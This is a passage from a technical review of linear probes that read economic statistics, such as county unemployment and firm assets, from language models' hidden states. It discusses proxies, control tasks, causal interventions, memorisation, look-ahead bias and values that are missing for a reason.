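Researchers can also detect a proxy by testing a probe on text to which its statistic does not apply. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) tried this with inflation in *Position*, a critique written partly in response to Gurnee and Tegmark. They used FOMC-RoBERTa, a small language model that other researchers had trained to label sentences from the US Federal Reserve as hawkish (in favour of high interest rates), dovish or neutral. They fitted ridge probes to its hidden states for Federal Reserve sentences to predict consumer price inflation, producer price inflation and government bond yields.

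The predictions went in the right direction but were not very accurate. Altmeyer and colleagues found that they were not significantly better or worse than forecasts from each series' own past values, after allowing for variation between test periods.

They then made up ten sentences in each of four categories: rising prices, falling prices, rising numbers of hawks and falling numbers of doves. The probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about rising prices than for random noise, and lower inflation for sentences about falling prices. It also predicted higher inflation for the hawk sentences and lower inflation for the dove sentences, though the effect was weaker. They argue that a model that understood the economy should not have produced this pattern, because bird numbers have nothing to do with consumer prices.

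The test shows that the probe's estimate does not depend only on prices, but several features of the design make it hard to tell what else it depends on:

- The bird sentences reuse the language of central banking. One blames an "excessively loose migration policy for hawks", and another warns of "hyper-hawk territory". The probe may have responded to this wording.
- All the rising birds were hawks and all the falling birds were doves. FOMC-RoBERTa had been trained to separate hawkish statements from dovish ones, and it may associate the birds' names with those positions. Rising doves and falling hawks, or sparrows in both categories, would have tested this.
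- The researchers wrote half of the sentences themselves. They picked the other half by hand from a larger set written by ChatGPT, after sorting that set by the probe's own inflation estimates. Such a selection can easily exaggerate the differences.

The probe may also miss distinctions that the model represents. FOMC-RoBERTa might represent "rising" and "about prices" separately. But every sentence in the probe's training data came from the Federal Reserve, so training did little to teach the probe that "rising" counts only when the subject is prices. The probe would then react to sentences about birds even if the model distinguished birds from prices perfectly well. The result is good evidence that a probe can succeed through a proxy, but it tells us little about whether the model represents inflation.

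Another example from Altmeyer and colleagues is weaker. They passed data on 4,217 places through a neural network with random weights, and a probe on the result recovered a rough world map. But the data included noisy versions of the coordinates, so the network only had to preserve them, whereas Llama receives only a name.

A test like the bird test would be easy to run on the economic data. A researcher could apply the Bank's trained probe for business establishments to hidden states from a prompt about the number of pigeons per 100,000 people. If the probe ranked the counties in much the same order as it does for business establishments, it would be responding to the kind of county rather than to the statistic in the prompt.

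### Evidence from counties and firms

Proxies such as region and county type cannot fully explain the results for county population. Llama often writes a county's exact population, which no combination of these proxies would produce, so the model must have stored those numbers in some form. It is less clear whether the model has stored statistics such as mortgage delinquency, because the written answers are poor and most of the evidence comes from the probe.

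Buckmann and colleagues report one result that counts against the simplest kind of proxy. They calculated the rank correlations separately within each state that has at least 50 counties. The probe did better than the text output in most of these states on seven of the eight variables they could test, all except population. They left out mortgage delinquency because no state had 50 counties with data.

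Any feature that all of a state's counties share, such as being in the South, adds the same amount to each county's estimate, so it can't change their order. The probe's ranking of Georgia's counties must therefore come from differences between them. On the world map, by contrast, most of the accuracy came from identifying the country.

It does not rule out proxies that vary within a state. Georgia has rural counties, suburbs and college towns, and a probe that tells them apart can rank them by income or rent without any figure for either. The probe is also compared with the text output rather than with a fixed standard, so it can outperform the text with a fairly modest correlation.

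The firm data are more direct evidence that the probes read general facts. For most firm variables, Buckmann and colleagues' probes worked as well with a generic prompt that doesn't mention the statistic as with the usual one. The probes could therefore estimate a firm's total assets, return on equity and debt from the same 4,096 numbers, using different weights for each. The natural explanation is that the hidden state describes general traits of the firm, such as its size, industry and profitability, and that each probe learns how those traits relate to its statistic.

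Alternatively, because many kinds of text can follow a company's name, a language model may retrieve many facts at once when it processes the name, perhaps including some figures. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest this for places and dates. Adding a question about latitude or release date to the prompt hardly improved their probes, but they did not conclude that the model lacks the specific fact. Stored general traits would be expected to give equal accuracy with and without such a question, but stored statistics could too.

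For regions, by contrast, naming the statistic in the prompt helped, so the hidden state at "was" evidently depends on which statistic the prompt asks for. It could contain an estimate of the figure, or the model could just be recalling facts about a county that are relevant to, say, unemployment. Both explanations are compatible with probes failing to transfer from one variable to another.

The word order of the generic prompt may account for part of the difference. The Bank's example, "Orange County, California", ends in the name of a state, and the hidden state of a common word like "California" may contain more information about California than about Orange County. Gurnee and Tegmark reversed such names, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", to avoid this. Testing a generic prompt that ends in the county's name would show whether the order matters.

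### Control tasks

The Bank's paper reports neither a static-vector baseline nor a control task. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to find out how much of a probe's success comes from the probe's own ability to learn.

A probe might predict whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or some other part of speech. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "cat" always has label 7 and "run" always has label 3. The labels have no basis in language, and the model can't represent them. A probe can still predict them by memorising each word's label, because the same words appear again in the test sentences.

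Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. If a probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels (both numbers are invented), its selectivity is only 5 points. Its high accuracy is weak evidence about the hidden states, because the probe could have memorised most of the answers. If it scored 70 per cent on the random labels instead, its selectivity would be 27 points and its accuracy would be much stronger evidence.

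This test does not carry over directly to counties. Each county appears only once, so if every county received a random number, no probe could predict the numbers for counties in held-out states. The score would be close to zero whether or not the real probe relies on proxies. The test can therefore reveal a mistake in the set-up, as shuffled labels do, but it cannot show whether the probe relies on a proxy. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the regression could not predict ISO codes from the vectors, which shows that it could not predict arbitrary numbers, but it still predicted calling codes through location.

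A control task for economic statistics would need a made-up statistic that general facts can predict. One could take public characteristics of each county, such as region, population density, the share of jobs in farming and the distance to the nearest large city, and combine them with random weights:

*u* = *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*ₖ*x*ₖ + noise

The *x*s are the characteristics and the *c*s are the random weights. The researcher would add enough noise that the characteristics explain the same share of *u* as they do of a real statistic, such as mortgage delinquency. Nobody has published *u*, so no language model can have learned it. If a probe ranked counties by *u* as well as it ranks them by delinquency, its correlation of 0.70 on delinquency would not be evidence that the model has stored delinquency rates. If the probe did clearly better on delinquency than on *u*, the hidden states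 would have to contain relevant information that the characteristics leave out.

### The missing baseline

Barenholtz recommends that any study of this kind report what static vectors achieve on the same items, and whether the language model's advantage is a finer version of the same sorting or something different. For the Bank's county data, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Keep the counties, the folds and the ridge regression from the original test.
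2. Fit the regression to four alternative inputs: a short table of public characteristics, the averaged word vectors of the county's name, the Wikipedia2Vec vector for the county's article, and Llama's hidden state at layer 25. Repeat the comparison with the hidden states compressed to 300 numbers, the length of the static vectors, so that length alone gives them no advantage.
3. Compare the Spearman correlations over all counties and inside each large state.
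4. In the training states, fit the statistic to the characteristics and the entity vector together. Subtract the fitted values everywhere, and train a new probe on the hidden states to predict what remains.

The second and third steps would show how much simple associations can explain. If the entity vectors alone reached about 0.70 on mortgage delinquency, the words that appear near each county's name in text would be enough to explain the Bank's result on that variable. Averaged word vectors would probably do worse than they did on world places, because county names like Washington and Jefferson recur in many states, and the state's name can't distinguish the counties within it.

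The fourth step is aimed at the statistic itself. The subtraction leaves the difference between a county and others of its type, as when a rural Southern county has unusually few missed mortgage payments. A probe that relied only on the listed characteristics could not predict these differences in U.S. states left out of its training. A probe that did predict them would be using information more specific to the county's mortgages, though that information could still be a proxy that the table leaves out.

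The same design would work for firms, using industry and size as the characteristics, much as in He's study of news headlines. This comparison matters especially for the Bank's firms, because the original test did not hold out whole industries. A probe could learn from some banks that banks have large balance sheets, then rank the other banks near the top for total assets without reading any figure for them.

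## Does the model use the information that the probe finds?

Even if a probe can recover a statistic from the hidden state, the model may not use that information when it writes its own figure. *Representation Without Control* (2026), which tests language models for a bias seen in human investors, calls representations "epiphenomenal" if they are readable but have no causal connection to the output.

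The Bank's own results suggest that some of the economic information the probe finds has little effect on the model's answers. The probe ranked US counties by number of business establishments fairly well, while the figures the model wrote were useless for this. If the written figures rose and fell with the quantity that the probe reads, they would rank the counties far better. So either the model hardly uses this quantity when it answers, or something else outweighs it. The unemployment results are harder to interpret, because the probe and the text output were about equally accurate but could have reached that accuracy in different ways.

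### Swapping part of a hidden state

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change it inside the model and watch the answer. Take two people, one born in the 1920s (the base) and one in the 1980s (the source), and a direction **v** of length 1 that might encode birth year. A hidden state's component along this direction is the product **v**·**h**. The researcher runs the prompt about the base person, gives the hidden state the source person's component, and lets the model carry on from there:

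**h**′ = **h**(base) + (**v**·**h**(source) − **v**·**h**(base)) **v**

If the component along **v** is 0.5 for the base person and 3.0 for the source, replacing the first with the second adds 2.5**v** to the base person's hidden state. Everything at right angles to **v** stays the same, including whatever else the model represents there about the base person. If the model uses **v** for birth years, it should write a year in or near the 1980s. If it still writes a year in the 1920s, it does not use **v**, at least not at that layer and token.

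Researchers can also add a chosen amount of **v** without a source person, or remove the direction altogether and measure how much worse the model performs. Elazar and colleagues took the second approach in work that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarises.

### Moving birth years and populations

Heinzerling and Inui (2024) give the best evidence that models use directions for numbers, in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They chose six properties, such as birth year, population and elevation, and took 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They used partial least squares, a regression method that looks for a few directions that covary strongly with the target. They predicted the model's own answers, rather than official figures as the Bank did. For birth years in Llama 2 13B, seven directions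 were enough for an R² of 0.91.

To test these directions, they edited the model's hidden states for 100 other people or places per property, varying the strength of the edit in 80 steps from strongly negative to strongly positive. They made each edit in five neighbouring layers and on up to four tokens around the name, because later layers can partly undo a change made in only one place. Without edits, the model correctly gave 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's year of birth. As they moved further along one of the directions, the answer became 1929, 1957, 1968 and then 2012. In the opposite direction, it became 1882 and then 1880.

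The model's answers about population changed less smoothly. Its answer for the German town of Zittau jumped from 40,000 to 10 million at the first step, then to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui point out that the last two are familiar figures for China and the world. The edit evidently pushed the model towards larger numbers, but not with the precision that a county statistic would need.

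How easily a property could be decoded poorly predicted how well the edits worked. Elevation was the hardest property to decode, with an R² of 0.43, yet the answers followed the edits closely, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.88. Population and longitude were easier to decode, with an R² of at least 0.79, but the answers followed those edits less closely, with average correlations of 0.65 and 0.55.

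The edits also changed answers to other questions. Moving a person along a birth-year direction changed the stated year of death too, with a correlation of 0.68. This is reasonable, since people born later tend to die later. But in Llama 2 7B the average effect was 0.65 on the intended property and 0.53 on the others, which is hard to explain by real relationships between the properties alone. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have a shared code for "small" and "large" that it converts into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. In the 13B model the two averages were further apart, at 0.85 and 0.58.

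In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested whether models also use such directions to compare people. Their main model was Llama 3 8B, which the Bank also used. They asked questions like "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" and edited the hidden state at the second name along such a direction. This reversed the answer more often than edits along random directions did. The difference was smaller for latitudes, but the model was barely better than chance at comparing latitudes even without edits.

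The edits worked only in about the first half of the layers. By then, attention has probably carried the relevant information from the name to later tokens, so changing the name's hidden state no longer affects the output. A probe on the name could still succeed in those later layers, but it would be reading a copy that the model no longer uses. El-Shangiti and colleagues list financial data among the properties they have not tested.

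### Moving cities

Buckmann and colleagues ran no interventions. They cite *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) for a causal link between hidden states and text output. Chen and colleagues trained a probe to predict a city's coordinates from the hidden states of two small models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa. They then adjusted the hidden state step by step to move the probe's estimate closer to the city's true location or further away from it.

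Chen and colleagues made these changes at layer 12 of GPT-Neo and had the model complete a sentence saying which country the city is in. Accuracy rose by only 0.18 percentage points when they moved the estimate closer to the truth, but fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero, when they moved it away. They suspect the gain was small because the model was already close to the best it could do.

The collapse is weaker evidence than it seems, because taking 80 steps away from the true location could produce a hidden state unlike any that occurs naturally, and a model may fail on such a state whether or not it uses coordinates. A more specific test is to move a city to a chosen place and see whether the answer changes to match. When the researchers moved Tokyo to Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change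 the predicted country. But those scores came from a separate classifier they had trained on GPT-Neo's last layer, so this test does not show what the model itself would have written.

### Decodable information with little effect

Other studies have found probes that rely mostly on information with little effect on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) examined a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B. They split the hidden states into features and ranked them both by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how much they affected the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped the output in up to 27 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1 per cent for random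 features.

A model may also rely less on a quantity than on the separate facts from which it could be estimated. Comparing lengths such as 3 metres and 250 centimetres requires the difference between them in a common unit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that this difference can be decoded from the hidden states of Qwen3 4B, but that changing the difference between the bare numbers, or between the units, steered the model's answer more directly. Similarly, a probe might combine a county's industries and income into a good estimate of unemployment, while the model's answer depends on those facts separately.

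### A probe that predicts well and changes nothing

How a researcher fits the probe also affects whether it finds a direction that the model uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) showed this on Llama 2 7B with 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. Each prompt gave a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next token was the digit for the decade. They averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by the model's probabilities. For example, an 80 per cent chance of "2" and a 20 per cent chance of "3" gives 2.2.

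They then swapped components between pairs of people at layer 8, as described above. Their intervention loss is the average squared difference between the decade the model outputs after the swap and the source person's true decade. If the source was born in the 1980s and the output stays at 2.2, the loss for that pair is (8 − 2.2)², or about 34.

They compared three directions. Two came from linear probes for birth year, one without a penalty and one with a ridge penalty. They fitted ridge probes with a range of values of *λ* and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. They chose the third direction without regard to decoding, using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until swaps along it have the intended effect on the output.

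| Direction | Probe error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Ridge probe, *λ* = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The probe error is the mean squared error on the people used for fitting, scaled so that always guessing the average year scores 1. The probe without a penalty had by far the lowest error, but its intervention loss of 13.7 is the same as with no intervention. Swapping the probe's component between a person born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s left the model's answer practically unchanged.

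#### Why the penalty matters

The explanation lies in the formula for the ridge weight from the example of three invented counties. It applies along each principal component of the hidden states:

*w* = Σ*zf* / (Σ*z*² + *λ*)

where *z* is a training example's activation along the direction and *f* is its centred target. If a direction hardly varies, Σ*z*² is tiny. Without a penalty, dividing by it turns even a very weak relation with the target into a large weight.

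In the example, the centred unemployment rates were −2, −0.2 and 2.2. Now give the hidden state a second, much quieter activation.

| County | Strong activation | Quiet activation | Strong × 2.1 | Quiet × 10 | Estimate without penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.01 | −2.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.01 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 6.2 |

When *λ* is zero, the quiet direction's weight is Σ*zf*/Σ*z*² = 0.006/0.0006 = 10, and the strong direction's is 2.1. With both directions, the probe reproduces all three rates exactly. When *λ* is 2, the quiet direction's weight drops to 0.006/2.0006, or about 0.003, while the strong direction's halves to 1.05.

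Without a penalty, the probe's estimates still come almost entirely from the strong activation, because the quiet one contributes at most 0.2 points. But the probe's direction is set by its weights, and 96 per cent of the squared weight is on the quiet activation. Suppose that the model's answer depends only on the strong activation, and a researcher replaces county 1's component along this direction with county 3's. The strong activation moves from −1 to about −0.92, only 4 per cent of the way to county 3's value, so the answer hardly changes. The quiet activation moves to about 0.41, roughly 20 times its largest natural value. With the ridge weights, the same swap moves the strong activation almost all the way to county 3's value. So a probe can decode information that the model uses, even though changing the activations along the probe's direction can have almost no effect on the answer.

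With real data, the weak relation can be due to chance. In a sample of *n* people, an unpenalised probe typically gives a direction unrelated to the target a weight of about *σ*_f/(*σ*_z√*n*), where *σ*_f and *σ*_z are the standard deviations of the target and the activation. This weight grows without limit as *σ*_z approaches zero. In Llama 2, 3,976 of the 4,096 principal components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero, which is what sampling noise would produce. Emneby and colleagues also searched the 100 components with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe for any combination that would change the output, and found none.

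#### Accurate on new data and still inert

The usual check, testing a probe on new examples, would have revealed the problem in Llama 2. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on 80 per cent of the people, the probe without a penalty had an error of 0.05 on those people and 0.38 on the rest. The ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

The check failed in their other experiment, which used a small transformer that other researchers had trained to predict symbols from a simple random process. The process has three hidden states, and the best possible predictor has to track the probability of each. The probe without a penalty estimated these probabilities with an error of 0.0004 on sequences not used for fitting, compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe. But moving the network's activations along the unpenalised probe's directions had almost no effect on its predictions, while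 moving them along the ridge probe's directions changed the predictions mostly as intended.

#### How much control the ridge probe has

As the penalty increased, the probe's fit always got worse, but the intervention loss first fell and then rose. The best ridge direction was also fairly close to the direction trained on interventions, even though causal information was used only to choose *λ*. For comparison, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would be almost at right angles.

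The control was only partial, however. If every swap moved the output the same fraction of the way to the source's decade, a loss of 7.1 would correspond to 28 per cent of the way, and 6.4 to 32 per cent. The losses alone don't establish that the output moved this far, because an edit that merely made the model unsure of the decade could score nearly as well. With randomly paired people, a loss of 13.7 for doing nothing implies that an output fixed at the average decade would score about 7. Plotting the output against the source's decade for people with the same original decade would show whether the output follows the source. The result also comes from one property in one language model, and Emneby and colleagues do not claim that ridge regression always finds a direction the model uses.

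### What this means for the economic probes

Buckmann and colleagues used ridge regression, which partly protects their probes from quiet directions. When they first reduced the hidden states to 25 principal components, they removed those directions completely. But they chose *λ* to minimize prediction error on held-out groups, which guards against chance correlations that disappear in other states but not against directions that correlate with unemployment in every state without affecting the model's answer. They also chose layer 25 because probes predicted best there, whereas Emneby and colleagues chose layer 8 because interventions worked best there.

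A test for unemployment could run as follows:

1. Pair counties within the same state, such as Orange and Kern in California, so that the state in the prompt stays the same. Draw many written answers for each county and record the average. Suppose these averages are 3.1 and 7.0 per cent (both numbers are invented).
2. Fit ridge probes to the official rates at several layers, with a wide range of penalties. Use swaps between counties in the training states to choose the layer and the penalty.
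3. In the held-out states, swap the chosen component from one county's hidden state into the other's. Try this at the county's name as well as at "was", and keep the edit in place while the model writes the whole number.
4. Repeat the swaps with random directions, with probes fitted to shuffled rates, and with a direction fitted to the model's own answers.
5. Make the same swaps in prompts about rent, population and income.

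If the model uses the direction, Orange County's average should rise from 3.1 towards 7.0. The target is 7.0, the figure the model normally writes for Kern, rather than the official 7.8, because even a perfect swap could at best make the model answer as it does for Kern. The fifth step is needed because changing a direction for general prosperity would also change the written unemployment rate. If incomes and rents moved just as much, the model would be using a proxy.

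A failed swap would be less informative, because the model might store the same information in several places or later layers might undo the change. But if the swap worked with the direction fitted to the model's own answers and failed with the one fitted to official rates, that would be good evidence that the probe finds information the model does not use.

Business establishments would be a useful second case. If swaps changed the written figure in the right direction, the model would be able to use the information, but something else would normally outweigh it. Developers would then have reason to try a better prompt or a small amount of further training.

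### Why imputation can still work

Filling in a missing value does not require the model to use the probe's direction. The probe's estimate is accurate as long as the relation between hidden states and the statistic is the same in counties with missing values as in those with known values. The calculation does not use the model's written answer, and in the Bank's imputation tests the prompt did not name a statistic.

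In the small transformer, the probe without a penalty had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error on new sequences, even though the network's predictions did not depend on that probe's direction at all. It was therefore the better choice for anyone who only wanted estimates. Likewise, a statistical office that wants to fill gaps in a table should choose *λ* by the error on held-out counties.

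## Could leakage, memorised data or study design explain the results?

The error on held-out counties is a good guide to the error on missing values only if the two groups of counties are alike. In the Bank's tests, they differ in two ways. Agencies published the 2019 county figures before the models' 2023 training cutoff, so the models may have memorised them. And in the imputation tests, the researchers deleted values at random, whereas real data are usually missing for a reason. Some technical choices could also have biased the comparison between the probe and the text output.

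### Figures the model may have memorised

If Kern County's unemployment rate was in the language model's training data, the hidden states may still contain it after it is deleted from a table. The imputation method would then partly recover a known figure instead of estimating an unknown one.

Memorisation hardly affects the claim that hidden states contain information missing from the text output. The hidden states and the text come from the same model, so both can reflect memorised figures, and a memorised rate that the model fails to output would clearly be unstated knowledge. Memorisation probably reduces the probe's lead over the text output, because the text output does best on figures that the model can reproduce from memory, such as county populations.

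Recall matters much more for a second claim by Buckmann and colleagues, that their imputation method also suits statistics that nobody has produced or reported for some places. They argue that the method relies on general knowledge of those places, not on recall. But they tested it only on published figures. If recall contributed to its accuracy, the method will do worse on unpublished ones.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for economic figures from before and after October 2023, when its training data end, to see how much recall can contribute. The table gives the average size of its errors.

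| Figure | Error before the cut-off | Error after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| US inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| US GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.6% | 16.9% |

For the four rates, the errors were six to ten times larger after the cut-off. The loss of accuracy should be smaller for an unpublished county statistic, for two reasons. National unemployment is among the most widely reported numbers in economics, so a model is far more likely to memorise it than a county's mortgage delinquency rate. Also, GPT-4o's training data contained no information about the months after its cut-off, but a model's training data usually includes plenty of text about a county even if nobody has published its delinquency rate.

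Models also recall some statistics better than others. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 without web access. For the 2010s, the model's typical error was 0.07 points on unemployment, 1.07 on annualised GDP growth and 2.60 on growth in industrial production. The last two series are more volatile and so harder to estimate, but the model also missed most of their quarterly swings. Its errors roughly doubled in the months before its April 2024 cut-off, perhaps because less text about those months existed. The Bank's firm data describe the end of 2022, shortly before the models' 2023 cut-offs, so the models may have memorised fewer of those figures than of the regional ones from 2019.

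Llama may have memorised mortgage delinquency rates even though its written answers about them are poor. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that any recall test gives only a lower bound on what a model has memorised, since another prompt might retrieve what the first one did not. The Bank's own results support this caution, because if hidden states contain information that the model doesn't write, a bad written answer cannot show that a figure is absent from them.

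Lopez-Lira and colleagues also ran a test similar to the Bank's. They computed embeddings of unfinished sentences such as "In Q4 2020, the earliest estimate of the US GDP growth rate was" and used them in a regression to predict the missing figures. The embeddings partly predicted inflation and unemployment, which the researchers regard as a sign of memorisation. This is weaker evidence than exact recall, because inflation and unemployment usually change slowly. If the embeddings show only that a sentence is about the early 1980s, the regression can still predict high inflation from neighbouring quarters, much as a probe can use a county's region as a proxy.

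### When a test on known figures carries over

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, set out when accuracy on a researcher's sample carries over to the cases the researcher cares about. They call their condition "no training leakage" and apply it both to a model's written predictions and to regressions on its embeddings. For an item *r* that was in the training data, it depends on the quantity

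P(*r* in training | *r* in sample) / P(*r* in training) − 1

If 90 per cent of the sampled figures were in the training data, compared with 60 per cent of all the figures of interest, the share in the sample is 50 per cent higher (0.9/0.6 − 1 = 0.5). The measured accuracy is then too high if the model does better on figures from its training data. If the two shares are equal, the relative difference is zero and it causes no bias.

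A random sample from a known collection meets the condition, because the draw does not depend on what was in the training data. But the result applies only to that collection. Ludwig and colleagues add that a researcher who uses a complete collection can draw only descriptive conclusions about it. The Bank's county data are close to a complete collection, as they cover 3,142 counties in a single year. The results show how well hidden states predict those published figures, and any claim about unpublished ones needs further evidence.

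For example, suppose an office needs estimates for 500 places without published figures and tests its probe on 500 places that have them. If the model has memorised the published figures, the probe's typical error might be 1 point in the test and 2 points for the places the office needs (both numbers are invented). The office would then expect errors half as large as the ones it gets.

### Hindsight in back-tests

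A back-test applies a forecasting method to past dates and compares the forecasts with what happened. For example, a back-test might use hidden states from prompts about 2019 to check whether a bank could have predicted which counties would have the most missed mortgage payments in 2020. The prompts specify 2019, but the model was also trained on text from 2020 to 2023, including reports of what happened. This look-ahead contamination makes the method seem more accurate than it would have been at the time. The later text is harmless or even useful when the goal is to fill a gap in a table of 2019 figures.

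In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) measured how much forecasts of share prices depend on such hindsight. They gave Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. Their measure of recall is

P("up") + P("down")

The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up" for Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day its shares soared after news of a government loan. The measure's average across companies fell to almost zero right after the model's cut-off in December 2023.

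They then had the model judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company and used its judgements to predict the next day's return. Each step towards a more favourable judgement was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. This effect was 0.067 points larger, or about a third, when recall was one standard deviation stronger. In a second test, which used capital spending forecasts from earnings calls, the same increase in recall was associated with an effect about 12 per cent larger. After the cut-off, stronger recall no longer made a significant difference in either test.

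A similar test would work on the Bank's data. A researcher could ask Llama whether each county's delinquency rate was above the national median, again accepting "unknown" as an answer, and check whether the probe is more accurate for counties whose rates Llama recalls better. The comparison would have to control for population, because a model probably also has more general information about large counties.

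Telling a model to ignore later events does not solve the problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010. For quarters between then and its real cut-off, it still judged whether GDP growth exceeded 2.5 per cent with 98 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was 40 per cent for quarters after the real cut-off, but there were at most six of those. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 bills in the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore anything after a bill's introduction, it still completed 330.

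Crane and colleagues found a less obvious form of hindsight. Agencies revise GDP figures after first publishing them, and Claude's estimates mix the first and revised figures. When the researchers asked Claude for the first published figure, its answers best fit a weighted average, with a weight of 0.66 on the first figure and 0.34 on the revised one. A forecaster at the time would not have had the revised figure. The researchers also found signs that Claude's estimate for one quarter reflects surprises in the next quarter's growth. These signs appeared only after they controlled for earlier growth and professional forecasts, so they treat this result as preliminary.

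The size of the distortion depends on the task and the model. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models whose training data stop at different dates. For several models, it attributes a gain of 12 to 40 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in return prediction to look-ahead, but it attributes none for ChronoGPT, which did poorly overall. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) tried to remove the distortion by reducing the influence of memorised outcomes while the model writes its answer. This raised the rank correlation between performance before and after the cut-off from 0.78 to 0.85 across eleven models. The initial correlation of 0.78 means that the uncorrected back-tests had already ranked the models in roughly the right order.

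Memory can also make forecasts worse. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) finds that confidently wrong recall contributes more than a lack of recall to the disagreement between language models' forecasts and prediction markets.

### Choices in the Bank's study

Choosing layer 25 for its accuracy could inflate the probe's results, but any such effect is small. For the 8B model, the probe's average lead over the text output on county and firm variables is 16 points at both layer 25 and the last layer. Buckmann and colleagues also chose the prompt for the accuracy of its written answers, so the text output had a similar advantage.

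The firm data has no held-out industries, which probably favours the probe too, though nobody has measured by how much. But the overall result doesn't depend on the firms, because the probe's average lead across the 37 regional variables alone is still 18 points.

Computing the principal components from all places, including those in the test set, could help the probe slightly. But someone filling gaps in a dataset could do the same. The main results don't use principal components, so this choice affects only the side experiments and the imputation tests.

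Dropping impossible written answers makes the text output look more accurate than a user would find it. If 2 per cent of the answers were meaningless, keeping them would lower a correlation of 0.60 to about 0.59, so the effect is small unless such answers were common.

The heavy compression of Llama 3 70B and the milder compression of Qwen 2.5 32B also put the probe at a disadvantage. Fitting probes to compressed and uncompressed hidden states of the 8B model would show roughly how much accuracy the probe loses to compression.

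None of these choices comes close to explaining the 18-point lead. A much more serious objection to the comparison is that the probe was trained on true values.

### Values that are missing for a reason

Statistical offices often withhold figures for small places, and firms in trouble may report late or not at all. In an invented example, four counties have mortgage delinquency rates of 2, 4, 6 and 8 per cent. If their hidden states are practically identical, a probe can do no better than give each missing county the average of the known rates.

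| Missing rates | Known rates | Estimate for both gaps | Errors | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8, by chance | 4 and 6 | 5 | +3 and −3 | 0 |
| 6 and 8, because they are high | 2 and 4 | 3 | −3 and −5 | −4 |

In the second case, a test with random deletions would not reveal the problem, because a researcher can delete only known rates. Deleting the 2 gives an estimate of 4, and deleting the 4 gives an estimate of 2. The errors are +2 and −2, so the typical error in the test is 2 points, with no tendency to be too low. But the estimates for the real gaps are 4 points too low on average.

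A probe trained on known values estimates E[*y*|**h**, known], where *y* is the statistic and **h** is the hidden state. Estimating missing values requires E[*y*|**h**, missing], and the difference between the two expectations is the bias. They can be equal if values are missing only because of something the hidden state reflects, such as a county's size. Even then, the probe may have to extrapolate from large counties to small ones.

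The Bank's results give a rough idea of how large the bias could be. The probe's Pearson correlation for mortgage delinquency is 0.69, so the part it can't explain has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.69²), or 0.72 times that of the rate itself. Suppose half of the counties are missing, all distributions are bell-shaped, and the tendency to be missing has a correlation *c* with the unexplained part but is otherwise unrelated to the hidden state. The estimates for the missing counties are then too low by about

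1.6 × *c* × 0.72

standard deviations of the rate. With *c* = 0.3 this is about a third of a standard deviation. If exactly the upper half is missing, *c* is 1 and the bias is about 1.15 standard deviations. Better hidden states would help, because they would leave less unexplained.

Many counties have no published mortgage delinquency rate in the Bank's data, so the correlation of 0.70 describes only the counties that have one. If the others are mainly counties with few mortgages, the test leaves out the places where an estimate would be most useful. Language models may also have less information about these counties, since small counties probably appear less often in text.

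### What a statistician would need

Before publishing such estimates, a statistician needs to test the method on figures that cannot have been in the training data. Ludwig and colleagues recommend using open models with fixed weights and testing them on data published after the weights were released. Meta released Llama 3 8B in April 2024, so county figures for 2025 would qualify. A single year provides figures for thousands of counties, which largely avoids the small post-cut-off samples that Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn about.

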